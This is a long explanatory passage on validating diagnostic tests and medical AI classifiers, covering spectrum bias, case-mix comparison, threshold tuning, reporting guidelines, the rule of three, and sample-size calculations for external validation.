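David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein argued in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978) that a fair evaluation of a diagnostic test needs a broad range of patients with and without the target disease, including non-cases whose illness resembles it. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release. In the first report, from 1969, levels were raised in 35 of 36 patients with known bowel cancer and much lower in people without it. When researchers tried the test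 on patients with earlier tumours and people with other bowel diseases, it separated the two groups much less well.

Later researchers measured how much such choices matter. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity into one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer and colleagues, 1999) compared 218 evaluations of tests, and *Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Rutjes and colleagues, 2006) compared 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Both calculated how many times larger the diagnostic odds ratio was in studies with a particular feature than in studies of the same test without it. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of (80/20) × (80/20) = 16.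 The last column below shows how each result would change that test's sensitivity and specificity if the two changed equally.

| Feature of the study | Team | Relative odds ratio (95% interval) | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases and non-cases recruited as separate groups | Lijmer | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 87% |
| Different reference standards for positive and negative results | Lijmer | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 86% |
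| Severe cases and healthy non-cases | Rutjes | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 90% |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | Rutjes | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 83% |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | Rutjes | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | 74% |

The estimate for severe cases and healthy non-cases is the largest but also the least certain, since its interval is consistent with no effect. Lijmer's finding on separate groups is much firmer. That finding and the simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues give good reason to distrust a cohort assembled from two groups. The finding on referred patients shows that the error can also go the other way, because doctors refer people whose diagnosis is unclear, and any test does worse on them.

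These studies looked at conventional tests, but AI classifiers have the same weakness. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) examined a neural network that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. Most of the cases already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The overall figure therefore mostly describes treated patients, but doctors need the program for untreated ones.

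Severity also differs between levels of care. Van Maurik and colleagues describe a cardiovascular model built in specialist hospitals and applied by other researchers in general hospitals. The patients there were older and more often had diabetes or high blood pressure, yet fewer of them had the outcome, and the model severely overestimated their risk.

#### Adjusting for a different mix

If the paper reports sensitivity separately for each stage of disease, the reviewer can estimate what it would be in the clinic:

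expected sensitivity = sum over stages of (share of the clinic's cases in that stage × sensitivity in that stage)

Suppose a classifier detects 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones. In a cohort where 80% of the cases are advanced, its sensitivity is 88%. In a clinic where only 30% are advanced, it would be about 71%. The same calculation works for specificity, with alternative diagnoses in place of stages. It cannot be done when a stage is missing from the cohort, because the cohort provides no detection rate for that stage.

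Adjusting for prevalence alone is less reliable. In *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) show that the sensitivity and specificity of a marker that predicts a future disease, such as a gene variant that raises the risk of cancer, depend on how common the various causes of the disease are. In their numerical example, the marker's specificity falls from 88% to 82% in a population where the causes are more common. Someone who adjusted only for prevalence, keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed, would expect 85% of people with a positive marker to get the disease, when the true figure is 80%. The paper leaves diagnostic tests to future work, but Usher-Smith and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of diagnostic tests.

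### Comparing the case mix statistically

Comparing average age and sex separately can miss differences in how those characteristics combine. Thomas Debray and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, propose measuring how closely the validation cohort resembles the development cohort before interpreting any result. Riley and colleagues also recommend this. If the cohorts are similar, the test shows whether the model's performance is reproducible. If they differ, it shows whether the model transfers to other kinds of patients.

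#### The spread of predicted risks

The simplest way to compare the two cohorts is to run the model on both, convert each predicted risk to log odds, the logarithm of risk / (1 − risk), and compare the averages and standard deviations. A difference in averages suggests that one cohort has more cases of the disease relative to its size, or that its patients have more risk factors.

The AUC depends on the standard deviation of the patients' log odds, because similar patients are harder to rank. Suppose the predicted risks are correct, and the log odds are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in cases and non-cases. The AUC is then 0.86 if that standard deviation is 1.5, 0.76 if it is 1.0, and 0.64 if it is 0.5. A fall in the AUC in a cohort with a narrow spread may therefore be harmless, and a high AUC in a cohort with a very wide spread may only mean that the patients were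 easy to tell apart.

Riley and colleagues plot the predicted risks separately for people with and without the outcome. A test set with no cases is easy to spot in this plot because one of the two histograms is empty.

#### A model that guesses the cohort

Debray and colleagues also suggest training a membership model, which predicts whether each person belongs to the development cohort or the validation cohort. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* describes a recent use. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the pooled patients, using sex, the outcomes and all the predictors from their main models, and calculated its AUC for identifying the cohort. An AUC near 0.5 means the two cohorts look alike, and an AUC near 1 means they are almost entirely different.

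The membership model applies the same idea as a network trained to recognize the source of an image, but it uses the patients' characteristics instead of the image, so a high value may reflect a legitimate difference between populations.

A model does not always perform worse in a different cohort. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* tests a model for patients with a type of bleeding around the brain in many separate patient groups. The membership model's AUC was between 0.70 and 0.80 for seven of the groups and above 0.80 for five more, so most of them were clearly distinct. The main model still separated high-risk from low-risk patients satisfactorily in nearly all of them, but its calibration varied far more between groups. In one group the intercept, which would be zero if the average prediction were right, was −1.40, meaning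 that the predicted odds of a poor outcome were roughly four times too high. The average intercept over all groups was −0.06. A team that tested the model in only one group could therefore have rejected it or called its calibration excellent, depending on the group.

#### Why similarity scores can miss a case-free set

Neither comparison can replace counting the cases. Suppose the only difference between the two cohorts is that the validation cohort has no cases. A membership model that knows everyone's disease status can use it to guess the cohort, and its AUC follows from the formula for recognizing a hospital:

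membership AUC = (1 + prevalence in development − prevalence in validation) / 2

When the external set has no cases, the AUC for telling its patients from the development patients by disease status alone depends on the development prevalence. If half of the development patients were cases, the AUC is 0.75 and the difference is obvious. At a prevalence of 10% it is 0.55, and at 2%, as in a screening program, it is 0.51, which looks like an almost perfect match. In most cohorts, the cases' symptoms and test results would also raise the AUC, but only slightly with so few cases.

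Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Being External*, test an external set's size as well as its similarity to the training set. To measure similarity, they match each external patient to the most similar training patient and replace the training patient with the external one. They then compare the distances between patients before and after the replacement, and calculate how often chance alone would produce a change at least as large. The result, called the degree of correspondence, lies between 0 and 1, and they label values below 0.2 as low similarity.

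"The importance of being external" proposes a score for how similar an external dataset is to the training data, and applies it to a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from routine blood tests. Across eight external datasets from three continents, the model's average AUC was 0.84. The correlation between similarity and performance was 0.38, so similarity explained only about 14% of the variation in performance. The paper acknowledges that the score does not show which characteristics make two datasets differ, so a reviewer who sees a low value still has to look for the reason.

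The sample-size check is more useful for catching a missing class. The formula for the minimum dataset size, from Riley and colleagues, divides by the proportion of cases times the proportion of non-cases. As the proportion of cases approaches zero, the required size grows without limit, so no dataset without cases can pass.

#### When only the paper is available

Reviewers rarely have the patients' data, but they can still make a simple comparison of the populations. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model* did this for brain injury models, comparing the development and validation populations on setting, inclusion criteria, and the assessment and timing of the outcome. It rated a validation "moderately related" if only the setting differed, and "distantly related" if the inclusion criteria or the outcome did. The rating is crude, but it takes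 a few minutes and gives the most weight to the differences most likely to remove cases or redefine them.

### Equipment, dates and threshold

Even when a cohort's patients match the intended use, its measurements may not. van Maurik and colleagues report that normal values of the thyroid hormone FT4 run from 7 to 16 picomoles per litre on one manufacturer's analyser and from 11 to 21 on another's, so a result of 10 is normal on the first and low on the second. For carcinoembryonic antigen, one manufacturer's values are about 25% lower than the other's. Hospitals do not note a change of equipment in individual patients' records, so a dataset that spans several years can contain both scales without any sign of it. The reviewer should ask the laboratory or the radiology department when it changed equipment, and compare the average of each measurement before and after those dates.

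The dates also show whether the cohort is recent enough to reflect the current disease definition and treatment, but they should not overlap too much with those of the development data. Chen, Lu and Simonetti describe test data that resemble the training data "too well" as a common pitfall, for instance when both come from one hospital or from a random split of one database. They want the test set to represent the intended-use population while sharing as little as possible with the training set in place and time. These aims conflict when a classifier is for a single hospital, and test data from a later period at that hospital are the natural compromise.

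#### A threshold chosen on the test set

The threshold is part of the classifier, so researchers have to fix it before they see the results. Chen, Lu and Simonetti recommend locking the whole algorithm before anyone collects or unmasks the test data. Cohen and colleagues ask researchers to distinguish thresholds they specified in advance from those they explored afterwards.

A paper may contain only indirect signs that the threshold was re-tuned. It may mention an "optimal cut-off" for the external cohort, or the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which researchers often maximize to choose a threshold. It may also give different thresholds for the internal and external results, or no threshold at all. Another clue is that sensitivity stays about the same at the new hospital while specificity drops, as in the mitral valve study.

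A hospital may have good reasons to adjust a classifier's threshold to its own patients. Because this changes the classifier, the team then needs to measure its sensitivity and specificity on patients whose data were not used to make the adjustment.

### What the guidelines require

Most of these checks correspond to items in current guidance, which includes reporting guidelines for researchers writing a paper and appraisal tools for reviewers judging one.

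| Document | Purpose | Item most likely to expose a case-free set |
|---|---|---|
| STARD 2015 | Reporting a study of a diagnostic test | A table of the test's results against the reference standard |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting a study of a prediction model | The number of participants and outcome events in each analysis |
| PROBAST (2019) | Judging a study of a prediction model | Whether enough participants had the outcome |
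| QUADAS-3 (2026) | Judging a study of a diagnostic test | Whether the participants and target condition fit the review question |

STARD 2015 has the broadest coverage. Its 30 reporting items include the intended use, the eligibility criteria, the reference standard, how researchers chose the threshold, the severity of disease in the cases and the alternative diagnoses in the non-cases. STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds or modifies 18 items for studies of AI, including descriptions of the datasets. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers describe the target population and compare the evaluation data with the development data, but they need not fit a membership model.

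A study with no cases of the target disease could comply with both reporting guidelines. The researchers would include a table with two zeros in the column for cases and write that severity did not apply. Readers would at least see the zeros, which is better than seeing only an accuracy figure, but complying with a reporting guideline does not show that a study is fit for its purpose.

The guidance for PROBAST, an appraisal tool, suggests at least 100 participants with the outcome in a validation study, so a reviewer who applied it would rate a study with no cases at high risk of bias. PROBAST+AI, the 2025 update, also covers AI models and has reviewers judge a model's development separately from its evaluation.

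QUADAS-3 is the latest version of the standard tool for systematic reviews of diagnostic tests. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers first state their question and describe the ideal trial that would answer it, and only then look at the studies. They assess the participants, test, target condition and analysis for risk of bias, and the first three also for how well they apply to the question. According to *Quadas-3* (2026), reviewers now judge each estimate, whereas in the previous version they judged each study. This suits a test set without cases, which may give a sound and relevant estimate of specificity but can give none of sensitivity. The University of Bristol's *Relevant publications* also lists a separate framework for deciding whether a study's target condition is applicable, which is in question when a study uses a substitute label.

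#### Regulators

The FDA has no final general guidance on what a marketing application for an AI device should contain. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft, marked as non-binding and not for implementation. The draft's central advice on data, as quoted by MedTech Dive, is that manufacturers should "ensure that the validation data sufficiently represents the intended use (target) population". A test set with no cases of a disease that occurs in that population does not follow this advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. In August, the agency also began collecting opinions on devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before they reach the market (FDA, 2026).

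US federal regulations (eCFR) already set binding rules for some kinds of device. Manufacturers of software that screens retinal images for disease must provide clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, which they cannot do without cases of the disease. Manufacturers of software that helps doctors characterize suspicious lesions must describe test protocols and datasets that they specified in advance, which leaves less room for choosing a convenient cohort or threshold later.

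#### How well researchers comply

Audits have found that researchers only partly follow the guidelines. Daniël Korevaar and colleagues (2015) checked 112 diagnostic studies published in 2012 against the original 25-item STARD list and found that they reported an average of 15.3 items, up from 11.9 in 2000. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) assessed 152 studies of prediction models built with machine learning against the earlier version of TRIPOD, and the median study complied with 38.7% of the applicable items. Both audits predate STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI, so compliance may have improved. These audits also count whether researchers reported an item, so a study that reported zero cases would score as well on that item as one that reported 500.

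Manufacturers publish less than academic researchers do. Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of them (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Manufacturers may have validated the others in retrospective tests, which need no registration and can be adequate for measuring sensitivity and specificity. A hospital considering one of those devices would have to ask the manufacturer for the two-by-two table from each test site.

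## What a test set without cases can still show

A test set without cases is the right tool for measuring false alarms, and for a rare disease the false-alarm rate largely decides whether a test is usable. *The First Positive* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 250,000. Suppose a test detects every case and raises no false alarms among 13,000 people without the disease. On those figures, every positive result is right. If just one of the 13,000 had tested positive, a population of 250,000 would produce about 19 false alarms for its single case, and only 4.9% of positive results would be right. Sensitivity matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to 90% reduces the 4.9% only to 4.5%.

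To measure a rate that small, a team needs thousands of non-cases, and it can collect them without finding anyone who has the disease.

### A stool test for pancreatic cancer

Pancreatic cancer usually causes no clear symptoms until it is advanced. The main blood marker for it, CA19-9, also rises in other conditions, such as a blocked bile duct. In *A faecal microbiota signature with high specificity for pancreatic cancer*, Kartal, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) tried to detect the cancer from gut bacteria. They sequenced the DNA in stool samples from 57 newly diagnosed patients in Madrid and Barcelona and 50 hospital patients without the cancer, and built two classifiers from the amount of each species.

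Model-1 could use any species, whether more or less common in the cancer patients, and its AUC was 0.84 in cross-validation. But several of its species are also scarce in people with an inflamed gut, so the model might have been detecting illness in general. Model-2 could use only species that were more common in the cancer patients, and its AUC was 0.71.

#### False alarms in 25 other studies

The team downloaded data from 5,792 stool samples, collected by 25 studies in 18 countries, to find out how often each model mistook another disease for pancreatic cancer. The samples covered healthy people and nine diseases: chronic pancreatitis, type 1 and type 2 diabetes, colorectal cancer, breast cancer, liver disease, fatty liver disease, Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. The team fixed each model's threshold in advance, at the score that 10% of the Spanish non-cases exceeded. Any positive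 result in the downloaded samples counted as a false alarm.

Model-1 flagged 15% of the external non-cases on average. Most of its false alarms came from two Chinese studies, one of Crohn's disease and one of liver cirrhosis. Model-2 flagged between 0 and 5% of non-cases in almost every group. Its highest rate was 17%, in the same cirrhosis study, and it flagged fewer than 2% of people with type 2 diabetes. The diabetes figure is especially useful because people with diabetes have a higher risk of pancreatic cancer, so a screening programme might well start with them.

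Kartal and colleagues suggest that model-1 failed partly because Crohn's disease depletes *Faecalibacterium prausnitzii*, a species whose scarcity model-1 used as a sign of cancer. They also suggest that differences in laboratory methods and patients contributed, since model-1 raised fewer false alarms in the other studies of Crohn's and liver disease. They note that the Chinese patients were much younger, averaging 28.5 years in the Crohn's study and 50 in the cirrhosis study, against 70 in Spain. Age is a doubtful explanation, though, because the correlation they report between age and score is positive (0.16), so younger people should have scored slightly lower.

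The team could not have found this weakness in its own patients. In a separate German cohort, model-1 flagged only 2 of the 32 non-cases (6%).

#### Where the evidence of detection came from

The 5,792 samples provided no evidence that either model detects pancreatic cancer. That evidence came from the German cohort of 44 cases and 32 non-cases, where model-1 had an AUC of 0.83 and model-2 had 0.85. At the threshold set in Spain, model-1 detected 21 of the 44 cases (48%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 62%). The cohort also had a small flaw of the kind described for borrowed cases, because 12 of its cases came from a Frankfurt hospital that supplied no non-cases. By the earlier formula, recognizing that hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.64, although a model trained only on Spanish samples could not have learned to associate the hospital with cancer.

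Model-2 detected fewer cases than model-1 in both countries, even though its AUC was slightly higher in Germany. This suggests that the Spanish threshold was too high for model-2 outside Spain. As in the earlier scanner example, a downward drift in scores may explain some of its high specificity in the 25 studies.

Adding the CA19-9 blood marker raised model-1's AUC in Spain from 0.84 to 0.94, the best figure in the abstract. The 25 outside studies tested only the stool models, so nobody knows how often the combined test would raise false alarms in people with other diseases. The German data help little because 24 of the 32 non-cases had no CA19-9 result. Kartal and colleagues counted missing results as negative, so the marker could not cause a false alarm in those 24 people.

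### Blood stored before the pandemic

The makers of COVID-19 antibody tests had an unusually good supply of non-cases. These tests detect antibodies, proteins the immune system makes after infection with the virus, SARS-CoV-2. Blood that laboratories froze before December 2019 could not contain these antibodies. The FDA's *EUA Authorized Serology Test Performance*, a web page on the tests the agency authorized for emergency use, recommends this blood for estimating specificity and blood from patients with a confirmed infection for estimating sensitivity.

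A positive antibody result in blood from 2018 must be false, but one in a sample taken during the pandemic may be correct. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* describes 235 samples from UCSF patients who had tested negative for the virus in the spring of 2020. One sample was positive for antibodies, but the patient had been coughing for a month, so the result may have been correct and due to an earlier infection.

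Muench, Jochum and colleagues (2020) ran Roche's antibody test on 10,453 stored samples from blood donors and routine hospital work, and reported the results in *Development and Validation of the Elecsys Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Immunoassay*. Roche employed most of the team. Public Health England, then a government agency, evaluated the same test in Duggan (2020), *Evaluation of Roche Elecsys Anti-SARS-CoV-2 serology assay*. The table also includes Roche's first published figures.

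| Source | False alarms | Specificity | Infected samples detected | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche's first figures | 10 of 5,272 | 99.8% | 29 of 29 | 100% (88–100%) |
| Muench and colleagues | 21 of 10,453 | 99.8% | 184 of 185 | 99.5% (97–100%) |
| Duggan | 0 of 472 | 100% | 78 of 93 | 83.9% (75–91%) |

The specificity barely changed, but the sensitivity fell by about 16 points when another laboratory measured it. Timing explains some of the gap, because both of Roche's figures cover only samples taken at least 14 days after a positive swab, and Muench and colleagues found a sensitivity of 60% in the first week. But Duggan's figure for samples taken at least 21 days after symptoms began was still only 86.7%.

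Severity of illness probably matters too. Most patients in the study by Muench and colleagues had been hospitalized, for an average of 18 days. One person without symptoms had results that hovered around the threshold. The 185 samples came from only 41 patients, so the interval of 97–100% is too narrow.

Other researchers have also taken specificity and sensitivity from separate groups of people. *Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Antibody Development over Four Years in Blood Donors* used 4,044 donor samples from 2018 to compare the specificity of six antibody tests. Its sensitivity figure for Roche's test, 93.6%, had to come from a different study of infected people.

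Non-cases can also show whether a threshold could be lowered without losing much specificity. Roche's test counts a score of 1.0 or more as positive. Duggan fitted a curve to the upper half of the scores from uninfected blood and found that three standard deviations above the average was only 0.33. Duggan therefore concluded that Roche could lower the threshold with very little loss of specificity. The team needed infected samples to know that a lower threshold would also detect more infections, and some infected patients did have scores just under 1.0.

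### How precise a specificity is

The usual margin of error for a specificity, Sp, measured on n non-cases is

margin = 1.96 × √(Sp × (1 − Sp) / n)

For the team that flagged 100 of 2,000 non-cases, this gives a specificity of 95% ± 1 percentage point. The formula becomes unreliable when there are few false alarms. With none, it gives a margin of zero, which would mean the specificity is certainly 100%.

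A simple rule covers that situation. If a test raises no false alarms among n people, the 95% upper limit for its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it takes three steps to derive:

1. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of no false alarms among n people is (1 − p)^n.
2. The upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.
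3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and give it for samples of more than 30. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, so it is a useful check on claims about particular diseases. Muench and colleagues found no false alarms in 40 samples from people who had had a common-cold coronavirus. By the rule, the true rate of false alarms in such people could still be as high as 7.5%.

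Multiplying the false-alarm rate by 10,000 makes it easier to picture, so the next table gives that figure for several tests, including two others from the FDA's page.

| Test | Non-cases | False alarms | 95% interval for specificity | False alarms per 10,000 non-cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The made-up classifier | 2,000 | 100 | 94–96% | 500 (400–600) |
| Roche (Muench and colleagues) | 10,453 | 21 | 99.69–99.88% | 20 (12–31) |
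| Siemens Dimension EXL | 1,509 | 0 | 99.7–100% | 0 (0–30) |
| Roche (Duggan, 387 of the 472 samples) | 387 | 0 | 99.1–100% | 0 (0–90) |
| CareStart EZ | 80 | 0 | 95.4–100% | 0 (0–460) |

The last three tests all have a specificity of "100%", but the upper limit on false alarms is about 30 per 10,000 in the largest study and 460 per 10,000 in the smallest. The limits in the table are slightly wider than those from the rule of three, mainly because the agencies allow for error at both ends of the interval.

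In a real screening programme, some of the 10,000 people will be cases, so

false alarms = 10,000 × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

If 100 of 10,000 people have antibodies, Roche's test would detect nearly all of them and produce about 20 false positives among the other 9,900, so 83% of its positive results would be correct. That share would be 76% at the lower end of the specificity interval and 89% at the upper end. With Duggan's lower sensitivity, it would fall only to 81%, but the test would miss 16 of the 100 people with antibodies instead of at most one.

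A team can also calculate how many non-cases it needs to show a given specificity. Muench and colleagues calculated that showing a specificity above 99% takes 368 samples, above 99.8% takes 1,843 and above 99.9% takes 3,688. Each number is about 3.7 divided by the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. At these sizes, a test passes only if it raises no false alarms, so a team that expects a few should collect more samples.

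### Healthy volunteers and patients with similar symptoms

These intervals account only for chance. They can be misleading if the people in the test set differ from the people who will take the test, as healthy volunteers often do.

A classifier detects a disease through its effects, such as a shadow on a lung or a shortage of some gut bacterium. Other diseases can have the same effects, so people who have them tend to get higher scores than healthy people. Suppose a team sets the threshold so that 5% of healthy volunteers exceed it, and the scores follow a bell curve. If patients with similar symptoms but not the disease score one standard deviation higher on average, with the same spread, 26% of them will exceed it. That is 2,600 false alarms per 10,000 patients, compared with 500 per 10,000 healthy volunteers.

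Model-1's results in the stool study fit this pattern, as do the studies of test design described earlier. The pattern is weaker for Roche's test. Muench and colleagues chose 792 stored samples from people with conditions that might cause false positives, namely other infections, autoimmune diseases or recent vaccinations. Four were positive, a rate of 0.5% compared with 0.2% in ordinary samples. Four positives are too few to establish a real difference, but two came from people with acute Epstein-Barr virus infection, which suggests collecting more samples from people with that infection.

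A test's specificity can also vary by region. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus-2 seroprevalence in South-Central Uganda, during 2019–2021* used a rapid antibody test that had given no false positives in earlier checks on Ugandan blood. But researchers in other regions with malaria had reported low specificity for such tests, so the Ugandan team retested some of its positive samples with a second method.

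The right non-cases to test depend on the intended use. A team that has both healthy volunteers and patients with symptoms similar to those of the target disease should report a specificity for each group, because a combined figure depends on how many of each the team collected.

### Wording the claim

Kartal and colleagues describe their external test accurately in the abstract, where they write that model-2 was "highly disease-specific" when they validated it against 25 study populations. But the abstract also gives an AUC of 0.84, which belongs to model-1. *From Microbiome to Malignancy*, a 2025 review, repeats the 0.84 and then praises the "exceptional disease specificity" of a model built on enriched species. A reader could easily attribute both results to the same test, although model-1 flagged 15% of external non-cases.

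Reporting sensitivity and specificity together can also hide that one is based on less evidence. When Roche (2020) announced the FDA's authorization of its antibody test, it gave a specificity greater than 99.8% and a sensitivity of 100%, but the sensitivity was estimated from only 29 samples.

Small changes of wording prevent most of these misunderstandings:

| Misleading | Accurate |
|---|---|
| "Validated in 5,792 people" | "Tested for false alarms on 5,792 samples from people with other diseases or none" |

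| "No false positives" | "No false positives among 80 people, so the true rate could be as high as about 4%" |
| "Sensitivity 100%, specificity 99.8%" | "Detected 29 of 29 infected samples and raised 10 false alarms in 5,272 uninfected ones" |

The team with 2,000 non-cases could write a misleading summary in which every number is correct:

> We externally validated the classifier on 2,000 patients at a second hospital. Its accuracy was 95%, its F1 score was 0.97 and its negative predictive value was 100%, which confirms that it identifies the disease reliably in a new setting.

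An accurate summary of the same results, with invented details for the patients and the internal test, would be:

We ran the classifier, with its threshold unchanged, on 2,000 consecutive patients who came to a second hospital with a cough. None of them had the disease according to the reference standard. The classifier flagged 100 of them, so its specificity was 95% (95% confidence interval 94% to 96%), or about 500 false alarms per 10,000 such patients. With no cases in this group, we cannot estimate the classifier's sensitivity at this hospital. Our only estimate of sensitivity comes from the internal test, in which the classifier flagged 90 of 100 cases.

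## Getting enough cases for a valid test

The team that tested 2,000 coughing patients still does not know how many cases its classifier would miss at the second hospital. To find out, it needs more than a handful of people there who have the disease.

### What a few cases can show

Suppose a classifier flags every one of n cases. If its true sensitivity is Se, the probability of that result is Se^n. The lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval is the value of Se at which this probability falls to 2.5%, so

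lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

| Cases, all flagged | Lower limit for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 30 | 88% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 96% |

A classifier that misses a quarter of all cases would still flag three out of three 42% of the time, and ten out of ten 6% of the time. Even with no misses, it takes 36 cases to show a sensitivity above 90% and 72 to show one above 95%. The usual margin-of-error formula doesn't work when there are no misses, just as it didn't for a specificity with no false alarms. Holtman, Berger and colleagues therefore prefer exact intervals when there are few cases (*Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*).

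The AUC is just as unstable in small samples. In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg discusses a leukaemia study whose researchers held back ten patients to test their model. Three of the ten relapsed, and the model had put exactly those three in its high-risk group. Steyerberg simulated 100,000 tests of that size, and of larger sizes, for models whose true AUC was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

| True AUC | Perfect score with 3 cases in 10 | Score below 0.5 with 3 cases in 10 | 95% range with 3 cases | 95% range with 100 cases | 95% range with 500 cases |
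|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6% of tests | 15% of tests | 0.29–1.00 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.67–0.73 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 5% | 0.43–1.00 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.78–0.82 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1% | 0.62–1.00 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.88–0.92 |

Steyerberg calls a validation with three cases window-dressing, and advises researchers with small datasets to use all their patients for development and estimate performance by resampling. That is good advice for someone planning to split one hospital's patients at random, but it doesn't help a team that wants to know how well a finished classifier works at another hospital.

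### How many cases are enough

A widely used rule of thumb asks for at least 100 cases and 100 non-cases. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that even 200 of each can leave some measures very imprecise, especially the calibration slope. They propose simulating the planned study instead:

1. Assume how the model's predicted risks will be spread among the new patients, for example as they were in the development data.
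2. Generate that many imaginary patients, and give each one the disease with a probability equal to the predicted risk (or a distorted version of it, if the model is probably miscalibrated).
3. Calculate the AUC, the calibration slope and the other measures, with their confidence intervals.
4. Repeat this 500 times and average the widths of the intervals.
5. Change the number of patients until every average width is as narrow as the team wants.

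They applied this to a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, in a population where about 22% of the people tested have the condition.

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Participants | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.1 | 385 | 85 |
| Observed/expected ratio (log scale) | 0.2 | 1,379 | 302 |
| Calibration slope | 0.2 | 2,430 | 531 |

The study therefore needs 2,430 participants, including 531 cases. With only 100 cases, the interval for the AUC would be 0.09 wide, which is narrow enough, but the interval for the calibration slope would be 0.46 wide. Validating the same model in a population where 13% of people had a clot would take 3,156 participants.

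The target width is a judgement, and it strongly affects how many patients are needed. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, give formulas for doing most of these calculations without simulation, and free software that applies them. Their example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. Validating it with a calibration slope interval 0.3 wide requires 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 raises the number to 2,137 but makes the calibration curves only slightly more stable, so they consider the larger study hard to justify. They also recommend recruiting extra patients to allow for missing data. If 5% of records will be incomplete, the study needs 999 patients instead of 949.

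#### Classifiers that answer yes or no

Calibration does not apply to a classifier that outputs only "positive" or "negative". The size of the study then depends mainly on sensitivity:

cases needed = Se × (1 − Se) × (1.96 / margin)²

people needed = cases needed / prevalence

*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives equivalent formulas and suggests an interval no wider than 0.1, or 5 percentage points either way.

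| Expected sensitivity | Cases needed | People needed at 20% prevalence | People needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 246 | 1,230 | 24,600 |
| 90% | 139 | 695 | 13,900 |
| 95% | 73 | 365 | 7,300 |

The formula is unreliable when the expected sensitivity is close to 100%. At a threshold of 10%, the COVID-19 model has an expected sensitivity of 98.8%, and the formula gives a sample size of only 42 patients, about 19 of whom would deteriorate. If the model flagged all 19, the exact interval would run from 82% to 100%, almost twice the intended width. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* notes that simple intervals perform poorly near 0 and 1, but says that calibration will probably require a much larger sample anyway. A yes-or-no classifier has no calibration requirement to increase the sample size, so a team validating one should also check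 the exact interval.

#### Newer refinements

All these calculations need a guess at the performance the study is meant to measure. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single guess with a range of plausible values. A team can then choose a sample size that gives a 90% chance of a narrow enough interval, instead of one that gives a narrow enough interval on average. The paper also calculates how much a study of a given size would improve the decision about whether to use the model. For the COVID-19 model, this criterion required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely.

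For the AUC, Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size*, found a formula that fits in a spreadsheet. With C for the expected AUC, p for the prevalence and SE for the target standard error (0.02551 for an interval 0.1 wide),

A = C(1 − C) / (SE² × p(1 − p))

d = (1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C)

N = [A × d + √(A² × d² + 16 × A × (1 − d))] / 4

For an AUC of 0.8, this gives a sample size of 302 people at a prevalence of 50% and 4,252 at 1.8%. The number of cases needed falls from 151 to about 77, because each case can be compared with many more non-cases, but finding those 77 takes 14 times as many people.

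The TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline now requires researchers to justify the size of a validation study, as *powerROC* (2025) points out. Readers who find no justification can put the reported number of cases into the formulas above.

### Study designs

#### Consecutive patients

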